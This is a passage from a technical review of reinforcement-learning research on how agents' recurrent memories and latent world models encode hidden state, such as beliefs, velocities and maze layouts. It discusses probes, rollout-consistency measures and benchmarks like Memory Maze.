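Lambrechts and colleagues also measured how closely the information in memory followed the agent's return, its total discounted reward. They did this in three mazes and in two versions of Mountain Hike, where an agent climbs a mountain using only a noisy altitude reading. In the "varying" version, the agent starts facing one of four unknown directions and has to infer which one from how the altitude changes as it moves.

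| Environment | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50-cell maze | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 100-cell maze | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 50-cell maze with some random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The 0.82 is thus the highest of five results. Each result pools measurements from throughout training. Return and information both tend to rise during training, and any two quantities that improve with training will correlate. The agent's histories also change as it trains. An agent that keeps bumping into walls near the start visits few states, so its memory has less to carry.

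To control for the changing histories, Lambrechts and colleagues also fed the GRU histories from a fully random policy, which stays the same throughout training. The information in memory still rose. This is better evidence than the correlations are that training itself adds information about the belief. However, the more random the policy was, the less information the memory contained.

### Variables that do not matter

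Lambrechts and colleagues tested whether agents learn the whole belief, including the parts that have no bearing on reward. They added drifting numbers to Mountain Hike and to the 50-cell maze, which they ran with one such number and with four. Each number changes by a random amount at every step, and the agent receives a noisy reading of it. The numbers don't affect the reward or anything else in the environment, but they are part of the state, so the exact belief includes them.

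The GRU's information about the maze rose during training, and its information about the drifting numbers fell. Both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy. Most other recurrent units behaved the same way. The exception was a unit called the BRC, whose information about the irrelevant numbers did not fall in the maze. With four drifting numbers, its information about the maze did not rise either, and its return stayed low.

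The irrelevant information fell but did not disappear. With four drifting numbers, the GRU's memory still contained more information about them than about the maze. Lambrechts and colleagues attribute this to how unpredictable the numbers are, which leaves a lot to know about them. Some of this information requires no memory. After 25 steps, the latest reading alone gives about 3 bits of information about the exact belief over one number. The MINE estimate includes what the current observation reveals, so we can't tell how much of the remaining irrelevant information came from memory.

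Researchers often treat recurrent networks as belief estimators. *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability* (2026), for example, describes LSTMs and GRUs as "implicit belief state estimators". The experiment with drifting numbers supports a narrower claim, that training on reward adds information about the parts of the belief that affect future reward and tends to remove information about the rest. This is consistent with the no-aliasing bound, which requires an agent to distinguish two histories only if some test would expose the difference. A probe's failure to recover a fact that is irrelevant to future reward is therefore not evidence that the agent has a bad memory.

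### Navigation without sight

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) studied a harder task in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*. The agent has to reach a point in a simulated copy of a real house that it has never entered, given the point's coordinates relative to its start. It receives its own position and heading but has no camera or touch sensor, so every wall is hidden. Its memory is an LSTM, and it earns reward only for getting closer to the goal and for stopping there.

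The agent reached the goal in 95.1% of test episodes. Wijmans and colleagues also scored its efficiency, counting a failure as zero and a success as the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken. The agent averaged 62.9%. A hand-written wall-following rule always reached the goal but scored only 46%, even with an oracle choosing the better direction at each wall. Without memory, the agent almost never succeeded.

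The agent can infer that it has hit something when it tries to step forward and its position hardly changes. A linear probe on the memory predicted with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. Detecting collisions requires only a short memory, but the agent also used much older information. When Wijmans and colleagues limited the memory to the most recent observations, performance improved as they raised the limit to about 1,000 steps, in which the agent travels 89 metres on average. The limit puts the agent in situations it never met in training, so this is only a rough measure of how far back its memory goes.

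In their main experiment, they let the agent reach its goal and then copied its final memory into a second blind agent, which had to travel from the same start to the same goal. They had trained the second agent to use such memories, but the test houses were new to both agents. The second agent's efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first.

The memory explains only part of that 22-point gain. The second agent also scored higher because it attempted only the episodes in which the first had succeeded. Two control agents made the same trips. One started with an empty memory, and the other with the memory of an untrained network that had been taken along the first agent's path. Both scored about 13 points less than the agent with the trained memory, so 13 points is a better estimate of the memory's benefit. The untrained memory helped no more than an empty one, so the useful information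 came from training rather than from the LSTM's design.

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder to draw the floor plan around an agent's path from the agent's final memory. They scored each drawing by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained ones. The drawings combine what the agent remembered with what the decoder learned about typical houses. When an agent has walked along one wall, for instance, the decoder tends to draw a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor.

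The memory was selective. In 62% of sampled episodes, the agent made at least one detour that looped back on itself, and these detours averaged about 100 steps. Decoders could generally recover the agent's position 100 steps earlier to within about a metre, compared with 3.2 metres for decoders given a memory from a different episode. But they made larger errors about positions on a detour, and the second agent tended to leave out the detours, which are of little use for reaching the goal.

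The results were less clear for an agent with a depth camera. The overlap was 40.1% for the trained agent and 42.9% for the untrained one, but the trained agent scored higher, 61.8% to 53.1%, on a measure that gives equal weight to open and blocked space. Wijmans and colleagues consider this inconclusive. They suggest that a map emerges only when the task has no easier solution, and that a sighted agent may keep a sparser record because it can fill in the details by looking. If so, the blind agent built its map because it was blind, and successful navigation doesn't by itself imply a detailed map in memory.

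### Withheld observations

In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) trained agents with observational dropout, in which the policy receives the real observation with probability $p$ at each step. Otherwise it receives a substitute, which a second network computes from the last action and the previous observation, real or substituted. The policy isn't told which it has received. Both networks learn only from reward, so the second network isn't trained directly to make its substitutes accurate.

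In one task, the agent has to swing up a pole attached to a cart and balance it. It still succeeded when it saw only one frame in ten, and about half the time when it saw one in twenty. To find out what the second network had learned, Freeman and colleagues used it as a simulator. They trained a new policy entirely on its output and then tested that policy on the real cart.

The networks that had learned with 3% to 5% of real frames made the most useful simulators. Some of the new policies could swing the real pole up and balance it for a short time. Networks from agents that saw most frames were much less useful, because those agents had never needed good substitutes. Freeman and colleagues were surprised to find that some of the reward-trained networks worked better as simulators than a network of the same size trained explicitly to predict the next observation. This advantage disappeared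 when they made the predictive network ten times wider.

The reward-trained networks learned only the parts of the dynamics that the agent needed. One network simulated a pole that came to rest at a tilt. In a grid world where the agent collects apples and avoids fires, a typical network predicted the view well when the agent moved down or right, but not up or left. In a racing game, the agent could still drive with 70% of the frames withheld, but its network tended to leave out the car's forward motion unless a turn was in view.

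Freeman and colleagues also show that a controller designed for a randomly chosen, incorrect model of a pole will often balance the real pole near the upright position. Success at such a task is therefore weak evidence of an accurate world model.

These experiments cover only a narrow kind of hidden state. The networks have no recurrent memory, so only the substitute observation carries information from one step to the next. The cart-pole's state is fully observed except when the experimenters withhold it, and in the grid world anything that leaves the view is lost. Training on reward led the networks to carry a known state forward through a gap in observations, but the experiments didn't test whether it can lead a network to store a fact that observations stopped showing long ago.

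### Prediction as the training signal

Agents can also learn from their observations by predicting what they will see next. In *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018) compared several ways of doing this in simulated 3D environments. They collected the data with a random policy and did not use reward. One network learned to predict the next frame. Others used contrastive predictive coding (CPC), learning to distinguish the real future frame from a frame picked at random from the data. The future frame was either the next one or one up to 30 steps away, and in some versions the network also received the actions leading up to it.

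Guo and colleagues then trained probes to read the agent's position and heading from each network's memory. These are the probes' logarithmic losses for three of the objectives, averaged over two runs, where lower is better:

| Training objective | Maze | Hilly terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Next frame | 0.178 | 1.831 |
| CPC with actions, 1 step | 0.638 | 3.348 |
| CPC with actions, up to 30 steps | 0.182 | 1.589 |

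CPC did much better when it predicted further ahead. On the terrain, the typical probability that the probe gave to the true position and heading rose almost sixfold. In the maze, next-frame prediction did about as well as 30-step CPC. Guo and colleagues give no results for an untrained network or for a probe on the current frame alone, so we can use the table to rank the objectives but not to tell how much of the information came from memory.

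The memory also represented uncertainty. In one environment, the agent starts in either of two hallways that look the same from inside. The probe divided its probability between the two hallways until the agent was close enough to the exit to see out, then identified the correct one.

None of the objectives made the positions of randomly placed objects readable in the standard environments. Guo and colleagues suspected that the objects had too little effect on future frames. To test this, they built an ordinary room, where objects do nothing, and a teleporting room, where touching an object sends the agent back to its starting point. The probe's loss on object positions fell from 0.164 in the ordinary room to 0.086 in the teleporting room for 30-step CPC with actions, and from 0.148 to 0.108 for next-frame prediction. In their examples, the object vanished from the memory when the agent turned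 away in the ordinary room but remained in the teleporting room.

The teleports also change where the agent spends its time, and therefore how often it sees the objects, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result resembles the one with the drifting numbers. Training on reward favours hidden variables that affect future reward, while training on prediction favours those that affect future observations.

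*Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* (Gregor, Rezende and colleagues, 2019) explains why it helps to predict further ahead. Predicting the next frame perfectly would in principle require everything in the agent's belief state, but the last few frames nearly determine the next one, so training does little to improve the agent's memory of earlier frames. Predicting a frame many steps ahead can require knowing the layout, because that frame may show the other side of a building.

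They tested this in a simulated city of coloured blocks, using data from a scripted walk. A decoder drew a map of the city from the network's memory, and buildings stayed on the map after they left the agent's view. For every objective they tried, predicting further ahead improved both the map and the estimate of the agent's position, up to a point. The map's mean squared error was about 160 with a contrastive objective that predicted one step ahead, and about 117, or 27% lower, with a generative model that predicted 12 steps ahead and had an extra memory module. These two cases differ in objective, range and architecture, so the 27% drop can't be attributed to any one of them.

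The best training objective also depended on the hidden variable. The contrastive objective gave the most accurate positions but poor maps. Gregor and colleagues suggest that the network did not need a map because an accurate position is often enough to tell one frame from another.

Gregor and colleagues also added their prediction objective to agents that were learning from reward. The agents learned their tasks from less data, but their maps became either harder to form or harder to decode. Predicting further ahead still gave better maps, but the agents did not get more reward in the 3D navigation tasks. Gregor and colleagues suggest that the agents could find their way by permanent landmarks on the horizon, without a map.

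### Reward and prediction on the same tasks

Guo and colleagues' data and the city experiment involved no reward, so they can't show how much a reward-trained agent would have kept. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) compared training on prediction with training on reward, using small tasks where they could compute the exact belief. One agent learned both its memory and its policy from reward. The other learned its memory only by predicting observations and rewards, and a separate policy network learned from reward how to act on that memory.

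They trained one mapping from each agent's memory to the exact belief and another from the belief back to the memory. The first mapping works if the memory contains the belief. The second fails if the memory also keeps details of the history that the belief leaves out. MINE would not detect those extra details. On a gambling task with two slot machines, both agents played almost optimally, but the prediction-trained memory matched the belief better in both directions. The same pattern held across a wide variety of tasks.

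The difference affected behaviour when the agent had to seek out information. In one task, one of ten slot machines pays 5 points and the other nine pay 1. An eleventh pays at most 1, but the size of its payout identifies the best machine. A good agent therefore plays the eleventh machine first, giving up some reward to find out which machine pays 5. On challenging tasks of this type, only the prediction-trained agent learned the best policy.

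Kuo and colleagues' result qualifies Lambrechts and colleagues' finding but doesn't contradict it, because a reward-trained memory can contain a lot of information about the belief and still hold much else from the history. Kuo and colleagues' comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the training signal, because the prediction-trained agent also had to express its memory as a probability distribution, with a penalty that discourages unnecessary detail. The tasks also favour prediction, since nearly everything hidden in them affects the reward. In the T-maze with drifting numbers, by contrast, a prediction objective would encourage the network to track the numbers, because they help to predict the next readings.

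## Latent world models for control: recovering velocity from images

Velocity is the simplest kind of inferred information. A model can work it out from only two or three frames and needs it to plan any physical movement. For example, a controller can balance a pole that is upright and at rest, but a pole that passes through the upright position at speed will fall on the other side.

Velocity is harder to estimate than position, because dividing a small change in position by a short time magnifies any error in the positions. Suppose the frames are 0.02 seconds apart and the pole is 20 pixels long in the image. At 100 degrees per second, the pole turns 2 degrees between frames and its tip moves about 0.7 pixels. If the encoder's estimate of each angle is typically off by half a degree, and the errors are independent, a velocity calculated from two neighbouring frames is typically off by about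 35 degrees per second.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested how well three world models handle this problem. They used three simulated tasks: swinging a pendulum upright (Pendulum), swinging up a pole by moving the cart it hangs from (CartPole), and bringing the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher). The models learn in different ways:

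- DreamerV3, which uses the recurrent state-space model, learns to reconstruct images and predict rewards.
- TD-MPC2 does not reconstruct images. It learns to predict its own next latent, the reward and the total reward still to come.
- LeWM predicts neither images nor rewards. It is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which learns an encoder and a predictor together so that the predicted latent matches the encoder's latent for the next observation. An extra term in its loss keeps the latents spread out, so that the encoder can't give every image the same one.

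For each task, they trained four copies of each model on images and four on the true state, which includes the velocities.

### Two conditions for a faithful model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a latent world model faithful if it meets two conditions once it has seen enough of an episode. The first is that the latent determines the state: if two moments have the same latent $z$, they must have the same true state $s$. The second is that the latent dynamics match the true dynamics. If $\hat f$ is the learned dynamics model and $a_t$ the action, then

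$$\hat f(z_t,a_t)=z_{t+1}$$

where $z_{t+1}$ is the latent that the encoder computes after the action has really happened. A model that gives every history the same latent meets the second condition perfectly and fails the first. A model that records every frame and predicts nothing well does the reverse.

The first condition makes sense here because these tasks are deterministic and a few frames are enough to determine the state. No model could meet it for a covered coin, because the history doesn't determine which side is up.

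To test the second condition, they start a rollout at the beginning of an episode, give the model the recorded actions but no further observations, and compare its latent after $H$ steps with the latent computed from the real observations. Their measure, latent rollout consistency (LRC), is the share of variance that the rollout explains:

$$\mathrm{LRC}(H)=1-\frac{\sum_e\lVert z_{e,H}-\hat z_{e,H}\rVert^2}{\sum_e\lVert z_{e,H}-\bar z_H\rVert^2}$$

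Here $e$ runs over the test episodes, $\hat z_{e,H}$ is the rollout's latent, $z_{e,H}$ is the latent from the real observations and $\bar z_H$ is the average of those latents. A faithful model scores 100% at every $H$, while one that always predicts the average latent scores zero. DreamerV3 draws random samples during a rollout, so 500 rollouts were averaged for this model.

Scores are harder to compare between models because each model has its own latent space. As a check, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider decoded the predicted latents into physical quantities and compared those with the true states. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.81. The image-trained models did somewhat better on the physical measure, but the order of the models stayed the same.

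### Why a probe can miss bad dynamics

A probe normally reads the latent that the encoder has just computed, before the dynamics model has predicted anything, so it tests only the first condition. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider illustrated the consequences with a CartPole planner that used the true simulator instead of a learned model, which let them damage one part at a time.

First, they gave the planner the true state and added noise to every predicted transition. As the noise grew, LRC and reward fell together, but a probe still recovered the state perfectly. Next, they scrambled the state with an invertible nonlinear function and added the same noise. A linear probe did badly even without noise, and a nonlinear probe was perfect at every noise level, so neither probe's score followed the reward.

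The third case, in which the transitions were exact but noise was added to the encoder, shows a limitation of LRC. Decoding stayed accurate and reward could stay high, while LRC collapsed. A small error in the starting state grows over a 30-step rollout, but a planner that takes a new reading after each action gives the error less time to grow. A low LRC therefore doesn't show which component is at fault, or that the agent will fail.

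### Positions and velocities in the latents

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained nonlinear probes to recover each physical quantity from the frozen latents. They divided each probe's error by the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels, so 100% means the probe did no better than the control. Position errors were between 0 and 7% in most conditions and differed little between image-trained and state-trained models. Velocity errors were between 3 and 22%, and were much lower for the state-trained models. In CartPole, the median velocity error was roughly 2 to 15 times larger for the image-trained models, depending on the model and the velocity measured. The errors were also larger when the cart or pole was moving fast.

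Even an error of 22% is far below the control's, so the image-trained latents contain a good deal of information about velocity, although it is imprecise. LeWM's result is weaker evidence about its encoder, because the probe received three successive latents and could have calculated the velocity from them. LeWM's predictor also works from a short window of frames, so the information was available to it, but it may not have made the same calculation.

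To test how much the imprecise velocities matter, the researchers trained new CartPole models with the true velocities added to the encoder's input. They also trained TD-MPC2 and LeWM with one frame instead of the usual three. During a test rollout, the models received the velocities only at the start and had to predict everything after that.

| Input | TD-MPC2, velocity error | TD-MPC2, LRC at 10 steps | LeWM, velocity error | LeWM, LRC at 10 steps |
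|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 1.2% | 97.4% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Three frames | 11.5% | 29.6% | 10.2% | 96.7% |
| Three frames and velocity | 1.9% | 80.8% | 1.3% | 99.6% |
| One frame | 130.6% | 27.7% | 130.4% | 79.4% |
| One frame and velocity | 1.8% | 79.5% | 1.3% | 99.3% |

With one frame and no velocity, the error rises to about 130%, worse than the control. This confirms that the three-frame models get velocity by comparing frames. Supplying the true velocities reduces the error to 1–2% and makes TD-MPC2's ten-step rollouts much more accurate.

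With one frame, LeWM's latent contains almost no readable velocity, yet its rollouts predict most of the latent's variation, for an LRC of 79.4%. LRC only measures how well a model predicts its own latents, so it doesn't directly penalise a model for leaving velocity out.

TD-MPC2's rollouts are about equally poor with three frames and with one. This may be partly because they start from the first observation of an episode, and a model can't infer the starting velocity without an earlier frame for comparison. The test episodes begin at nearly zero velocity, which limits the effect, but some of the shortfall may still be due to information not yet available in the history.

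DreamerV3 was the exception. Adding the true velocities lowered its velocity error only from 9.5% to 8.1%, and its LRC at ten steps fell from 63.8% to 37.9%. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the cause may be its design, in which the velocity reaches the posterior but not the prior, which the model uses instead during a rollout. Because a probe could recover little of the added information from the latent, the experiment can't show whether DreamerV3 would predict better with an accurate velocity.

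Recovering velocity more accurately did little to improve reward. TD-MPC2's reward hardly changed and DreamerV3's got worse. With three frames, LeWM's rose from 151 to 178 out of a maximum of about 1,000, while the version trained on true states earned 757. With one frame and the true velocity, LeWM had an LRC of 94.4% even at 30 steps but still earned only 195. Thirty steps is less than a second of simulated time, and swinging the pole up takes longer than that, so a planner that relies on rollouts needs them to stay accurate for much longer than 30 steps.

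### Failure with nothing hidden

An image omits velocity, and it is also a complicated nonlinear function of the positions it shows. To separate these effects, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the images with CartPole's five state numbers, including velocities, passed through a fixed invertible function with zero to three layers. They trained each model on the result. This observation determines the state completely, so no memory is necessary.

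LeWM solved the task with zero or one layer and failed with two or three, and its LRC fell along with its reward. The errors in its latents remained small throughout. Its position error was about 0.5% with one layer and just over 1.5% with two. The ordinary image-trained model also failed, with a position error slightly above 1%.

The layers are linear maps with a nonlinear function between consecutive maps. A single layer is therefore entirely linear, and LeWM's failures begin with the first nonlinearity. The experiment used only one fixed function at each depth, so it can't establish how much nonlinearity a model tolerates in general. But it does show that a model can receive all the information it needs and still represent it too inaccurately to plan with, so bad rollouts from images don't necessarily mean that the model failed to infer what the images hide.

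### High reward from a poor model

Two versions of TD-MPC2 earned nearly the same reward on CartPole despite a large difference in rollout quality, as measured by LRC. The version given one frame and the true velocity earned 865 points with an LRC of 5.0% at 30 steps, while the version trained on true states earned 878 points with an LRC of 83.4%.

TD-MPC2 chooses each action by simulating many action sequences, each for only three steps. The network's reward head predicts the rewards during those steps, its value head estimates all the reward that will follow them, and its policy head suggests promising actions. The agent takes one action, observes the world again, and repeats the process. If the value head has learned that a certain swing of the pole usually leads to success, the dynamics model never has to predict the success itself.

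Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested this by removing all three heads and planning with the frozen dynamics alone. A trained probe converted predicted latents into physical states, and the planner chose the actions that brought those states closest to the goal. On Pendulum and CartPole, planning over ten steps or fewer gave almost random results. With horizons of at least 20 to 50 steps, the models trained on true states earned about 900 points, as much as their normal controllers, while the image-trained models reached only about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole. On Reacher, planning one step ahead was enough to earn about 950, and both kinds of model solved the task.

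The probe could have caused some of the loss, because it was applied to predicted latents that may differ from those it was trained on. But the models trained on true states used the same kind of probe and showed no loss, so the image-trained dynamics probably caused most of it. LeWM has no reward or value head as a fallback, which is consistent with its low scores from images.

The test rollouts used random actions, but an agent might predict better in the situations it normally creates, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider repeated the measurements on episodes produced by each model's own controller. LRC was equal or lower in every case except image-trained LeWM on Reacher, where it levelled off near 70% instead of collapsing.

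The study also examined a much larger TD-MPC2 model that its developers trained on 30 tasks from state inputs. Across the tasks, reward and LRC at 30 steps had a rank correlation of −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. On most tasks with a walking robot, the model earned nearly the maximum reward with an LRC close to zero. Poor rollouts are therefore not limited to models that take images as input. Rollouts were also worse on tasks with more state variables.

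This doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which covers agents that do well on a large family of goals, while each of these controllers has one fixed reward per task. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also acknowledge that the policy and value heads may hold predictive information that the dynamics model lacks, so a low LRC is evidence about only one component of the agent.

### Memory circuits in DreamerV3

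An agent may also need only a small part of its network to remember what its task requires. In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda (2025) looked for the parts of DreamerV3 that store memories and act on them. They used gradient descent to search for circuits, subsets of the network's parameters that can do the task without the rest. Some circuits kept the agent's full performance with as little as 0.16% of the parameters. The memory representations were also sparse.

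Full performance with so few parameters shows that the circuit is sufficient for the task, but not that the complete network works the same way, because choosing which parameters to keep is itself a form of training. A difference between the two is a real possibility, since applying the circuits as masks to undertrained models improved those models. The circuits appear early in training, so the undertrained models may already have contained them along with parameters that interfered.

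Sobotka and colleagues then used the circuits to edit the agent's behaviour after training, with an average success rate of 90%. This is stronger evidence that the agent uses the circuits, since changing them changes its behaviour. But they measured only task performance and behaviour, so the results concern the memory that DreamerV3 needs to act. The network could also hold information about the hidden state that isn't needed for the task, as the networks in the T-maze did.

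### Training on longer rollouts

LeWM is trained to predict only one step ahead, so representing velocity precisely does little to reduce its training loss. If a pole turns 2 degrees per step, a model that ignores velocity and predicts no movement is off by only 2 degrees after one step. After 20 steps at the same speed, it would be off by 40 degrees.

Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), in *world2vec*, from the same research group, built a model around this idea. Its encoder takes three frames, and its training penalises errors over rollouts of 10 to 40 steps. The dynamics model also predicts the latent's rate of change instead of the next latent:

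$$\hat z_{t+1}=\hat z_t+\Delta t\,\hat f(\hat z_t,a_t)$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between frames. The model learns from recordings of random actions, without rewards. One version prevents constant latents by contrast with other examples, and a second uses the same regulariser as LeWM.

Averaged over the three tasks, the two versions had an LRC of 98% and 96% after one second, compared with 52% for DreamerV3 and 16% for TD-MPC2. The comparison favours world2vec somewhat, because it was trained on the same kind of random-action data that the test used. Varying the length of the training rollouts gives cleaner evidence. When Schmidt and colleagues lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 20 in the regularised version, LRC rose from 59% to 90% on Pendulum, 62% to 99% on Reacher and zero to 86% on CartPole. Studies by Guo and colleagues and by Gregor and colleagues had also found that training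 models to predict further ahead put more of the hidden state into their memory.

Training on longer rollouts didn't always make the latents more informative about the true state. In the regularised version on CartPole, 40-step training made the latents predictable, with LRC reaching 89%, but a probe could explain only 39% of the variance in the true state, about the same as with one-step training. In the contrastive version, the probe's score rose from 64% with one step to 87% with 20, then fell to 80% with 40.

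Planning with the contrastive version scored 826 points on Pendulum and 895 on Reacher, but only 232 on CartPole. Schmidt and colleagues then replaced CartPole's images with a nonlinear mixture of its positions and angles, leaving out the velocities, so the model had to infer them from three successive observations. With this change, the model solved the task, and the reward fell only from about 850 to 700 as the number of mixing layers increased from one to five. A model trained without rewards can therefore infer a hidden velocity from nonlinear observations well enough to swing up the pole, although CartPole from images remained unsolved for such models.

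### Rollouts that preserve uncertainty

All these tasks have a single correct future once the velocity and the actions are known. When a history is consistent with several hidden states, a model that predicts one latent vector has no obvious way to represent the alternatives. *UWM-JEPA* (Radha and Goktas, 2026) presents a JEPA with a latent meant to represent these alternatives.

The latent is a density matrix, which physicists use to describe uncertain quantum systems. Its eigenvalues are never negative and add up to one, like probabilities. If the matrix has numbers only on its diagonal, it is an ordinary probability distribution. An observation changes the matrix $\rho$ in a way that can make it more or less certain. A step without an observation only rotates it:

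$$\rho_{t+1}=U\rho_t U^\dagger$$

Here $U$ is a learned unitary matrix (the complex-number equivalent of a rotation) and $U^\dagger$ is its conjugate transpose. This step doesn't change the eigenvalues, so the rollout can't add or remove uncertainty in the latent.

This suits a spring whose motion is deterministic, but a belief should often become less certain over time, as it does for the left-right object. UWM-JEPA can partly allow for this because its matrix covers two parts, and the loss and the probes use only one. That part can become less certain even though the whole does not. But information can also move out of that part, so the mathematical guarantee doesn't ensure that a hidden fact stays available to the probes.

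Radha and Goktas tested the model on simulated spring and cart-pole systems with hidden velocities. They compared it with an LSTM-based JEPA with the same number of trainable parameters. Before any rollout, linear probes recovered the velocity about equally well from both, with an $R^2$ of 0.90 and 0.89. They then measured how much the probes' $R^2$ fell when the models predicted the latent without new observations.

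| Steps without observations | Loss in $R^2$, UWM-JEPA | Loss in $R^2$, LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 0.413 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.091 | 0.013 |

UWM-JEPA kept far more information than the LSTM after one and three steps, but the LSTM lost less at five steps, the only prediction length on which both models were trained. The LSTM had no training signal to make its intermediate latents meaningful, while UWM-JEPA reaches the fifth step by repeated rotation, so its latents change more smoothly along the way. Neither model gave reliable results at 20 steps.

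In a second test, the models had to predict whether the hidden velocity would be positive five steps later, given the actions. UWM-JEPA was right 77% of the time with the correct actions and 64% with wrong ones, so its predictions depended on the actions. The LSTM gave the same answer every time and scored 53%. An LSTM that Radha and Goktas trained directly to predict the sign of the velocity reached 96%, so the architecture is able to do the task.

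UWM-JEPA learned to use actions only after Radha and Goktas changed its training targets. With ordinary recorded futures as targets, the action-dependent part of its dynamics shrank to 3% of the size of the rest. They replaced those targets with futures simulated from the same starting state under newly chosen actions, and the two parts became about equal in size. This method requires a simulator that can restart from the true hidden state, so it doesn't work with recorded video.

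Both tests check for a single velocity or its sign, so a model that kept only its best guess could pass them. Radha and Goktas say that they use "belief state" in an operational sense and leave open whether the matrix matches the true posterior. One could test this by giving the model histories that leave the hidden state ambiguous and comparing its latent with an exactly computed belief, as Shai and colleagues did with Mess3.

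## Maze benchmarks scored against perfect memory

A model can calculate a velocity from two or three frames, but to remember a building's layout it has to retain what it saw hundreds of steps ago. In *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, Jurgis Pasukonis, Timothy Lillicrap and Danijar Hafner introduced Memory Maze, a benchmark for this longer-term memory. They designed its probes so that a model that forgot nothing could get a perfect score.

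### The task and the recordings

The agent starts in a randomly generated maze that contains three to six coloured objects. It sees a small image from its own viewpoint, with a border in the colour of the object it has to find next. Touching that object earns 1 point, and the border then changes to the next target's colour. The walls and objects stay in place for the whole episode, which lasts 1,000 steps in the smallest maze (9 × 9 cells) and 4,000 in the largest (15 × 15). The agent has to remember the maze and keep track of its own position to take the shortest path to each object instead of searching every time.

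To test world models separately from agents, the designers recorded 30,000 episodes of 1,000 steps in each of the 9 × 9 and 15 × 15 mazes. In each episode, a scripted walker heads for randomly chosen points, with some noise in its actions. The designers train a world model on the images and actions, then freeze it and train a probe on its latents. One version predicts which maze cells are walls, and another predicts where each object is relative to the agent. The probe also receives the agent's position and heading, because the wall map uses fixed coordinates that no model could work out from the images.

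Only the second half of each episode counts toward the score. Near the start, the walker has seen little of the maze, so even a model with perfect memory would make errors. The designers chose the second half so that such a model could reach 100% accuracy on walls and zero error on objects.

### Probe scores

The designers tested two versions of Dreamer's recurrent state-space model. One is trained the ordinary way, with its memory reset to zero at the start of every 48-step sequence, and the other carries its memory over from one sequence to the next. They also tested a third model, which compresses each image separately and uses a simpler recurrent network to predict the next compressed image. For comparison, they trained a supervised network directly on the probe's targets, and they measured the score without memory by training a probe on the compressed current image.

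The percentages in brackets show how much of the gap between the current image and perfect memory each model covers.

| Source of the latent | 9 × 9 walls, accuracy | 15 × 15 walls, accuracy | 9 × 9 objects, squared error | 15 × 15 objects, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (constant guess) | 80.8% | 78.3% | 23.9 | 64.8 |
| Current image | 84.1% (0%) | 78.7% (0%) | 17.2 (0%) | 56.2 (0%) |
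| Recurrent state-space model | 89.0% (31%) | 80.0% (6%) | 8.3 (52%) | 39.5 (30%) |
| Simpler recurrent model, memory carried over | 90.0% (37%) | 80.2% (7%) | 7.8 (55%) | 34.9 (38%) |
| Recurrent state-space model, memory carried over | 94.0% (62%) | 80.5% (8%) | 6.2 (64%) | 33.8 (40%) |
| Supervised network | 99.7% (98%) | 88.5% (46%) | 0.3 (98%) | 9.2 (84%) |

In the small maze, the best world model gets about 5 of the 81 cells wrong, compared with 13 for a baseline that uses only the current image. In the large maze, it gets about 44 of 225 wrong, compared with 48 for the baseline. Almost all of its 80.5% accuracy in the large maze therefore comes from what mazes have in common. The models remember objects in the large maze better than walls.

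### The shortfall in the large maze

Even the supervised network scores only 88.5% on the walls of the large maze. It may be getting cells wrong that the walker never saw, in which case 100% is not a realistic ceiling. It may also have failed to remember cells the walker did see.

Unseen cells probably explain only part of the shortfall. If the network remembered every cell the walker had seen and guessed the rest as accurately as the constant guess, which is wrong 21.7% of the time, its overall error rate would be 11.5% only if an average of 53% of the maze remained unseen during the second half of the episode. That seems too much, because an agent that always takes the shortest path in these mazes reaches a new target about every 46 steps, so even a slower walker should cross the maze several times in the first 500 steps. And if half the objects had never come into view, the supervised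 network could hardly have reduced the error on objects from 56.2 to 9.2.

The benchmark's latents also appear large enough, since they hold about 2,000 numbers and a map of 225 cells needs at most 225 bits. More likely, the network has trouble learning to fit each new view into a map while keeping the rest of the map intact for hundreds of steps. The designers describe the supervised score as an upper bound only for models with a similar architecture. Measured against that score, the best world model covers 18% of the gap on the large maze's walls instead of 8%.

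One could settle the question by using the walker's recorded positions and headings to work out which cells had come into view by each step, then scoring only those cells.

### Perfect memory and belief

In a static, noiseless and fully explored maze, only one layout is consistent with the history. The belief assigns that layout probability 1, and an observer with a complete recording could work out the same layout. In other situations, perfect memory and belief differ.

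A recording contains no view of the unexplored parts of a maze, but the belief still assigns probabilities to what is there. Suppose the agent has found every object except one, which is equally likely to be at either of two places four cells apart. The benchmark's object probe has to output a single position. Its average squared error is lowest, at 4, if it outputs the midpoint, and rises to 8 if it outputs one of the two places. A latent that stored only the midpoint would therefore score as well as one that stored the whole belief, even though the object can't be at the midpoint.

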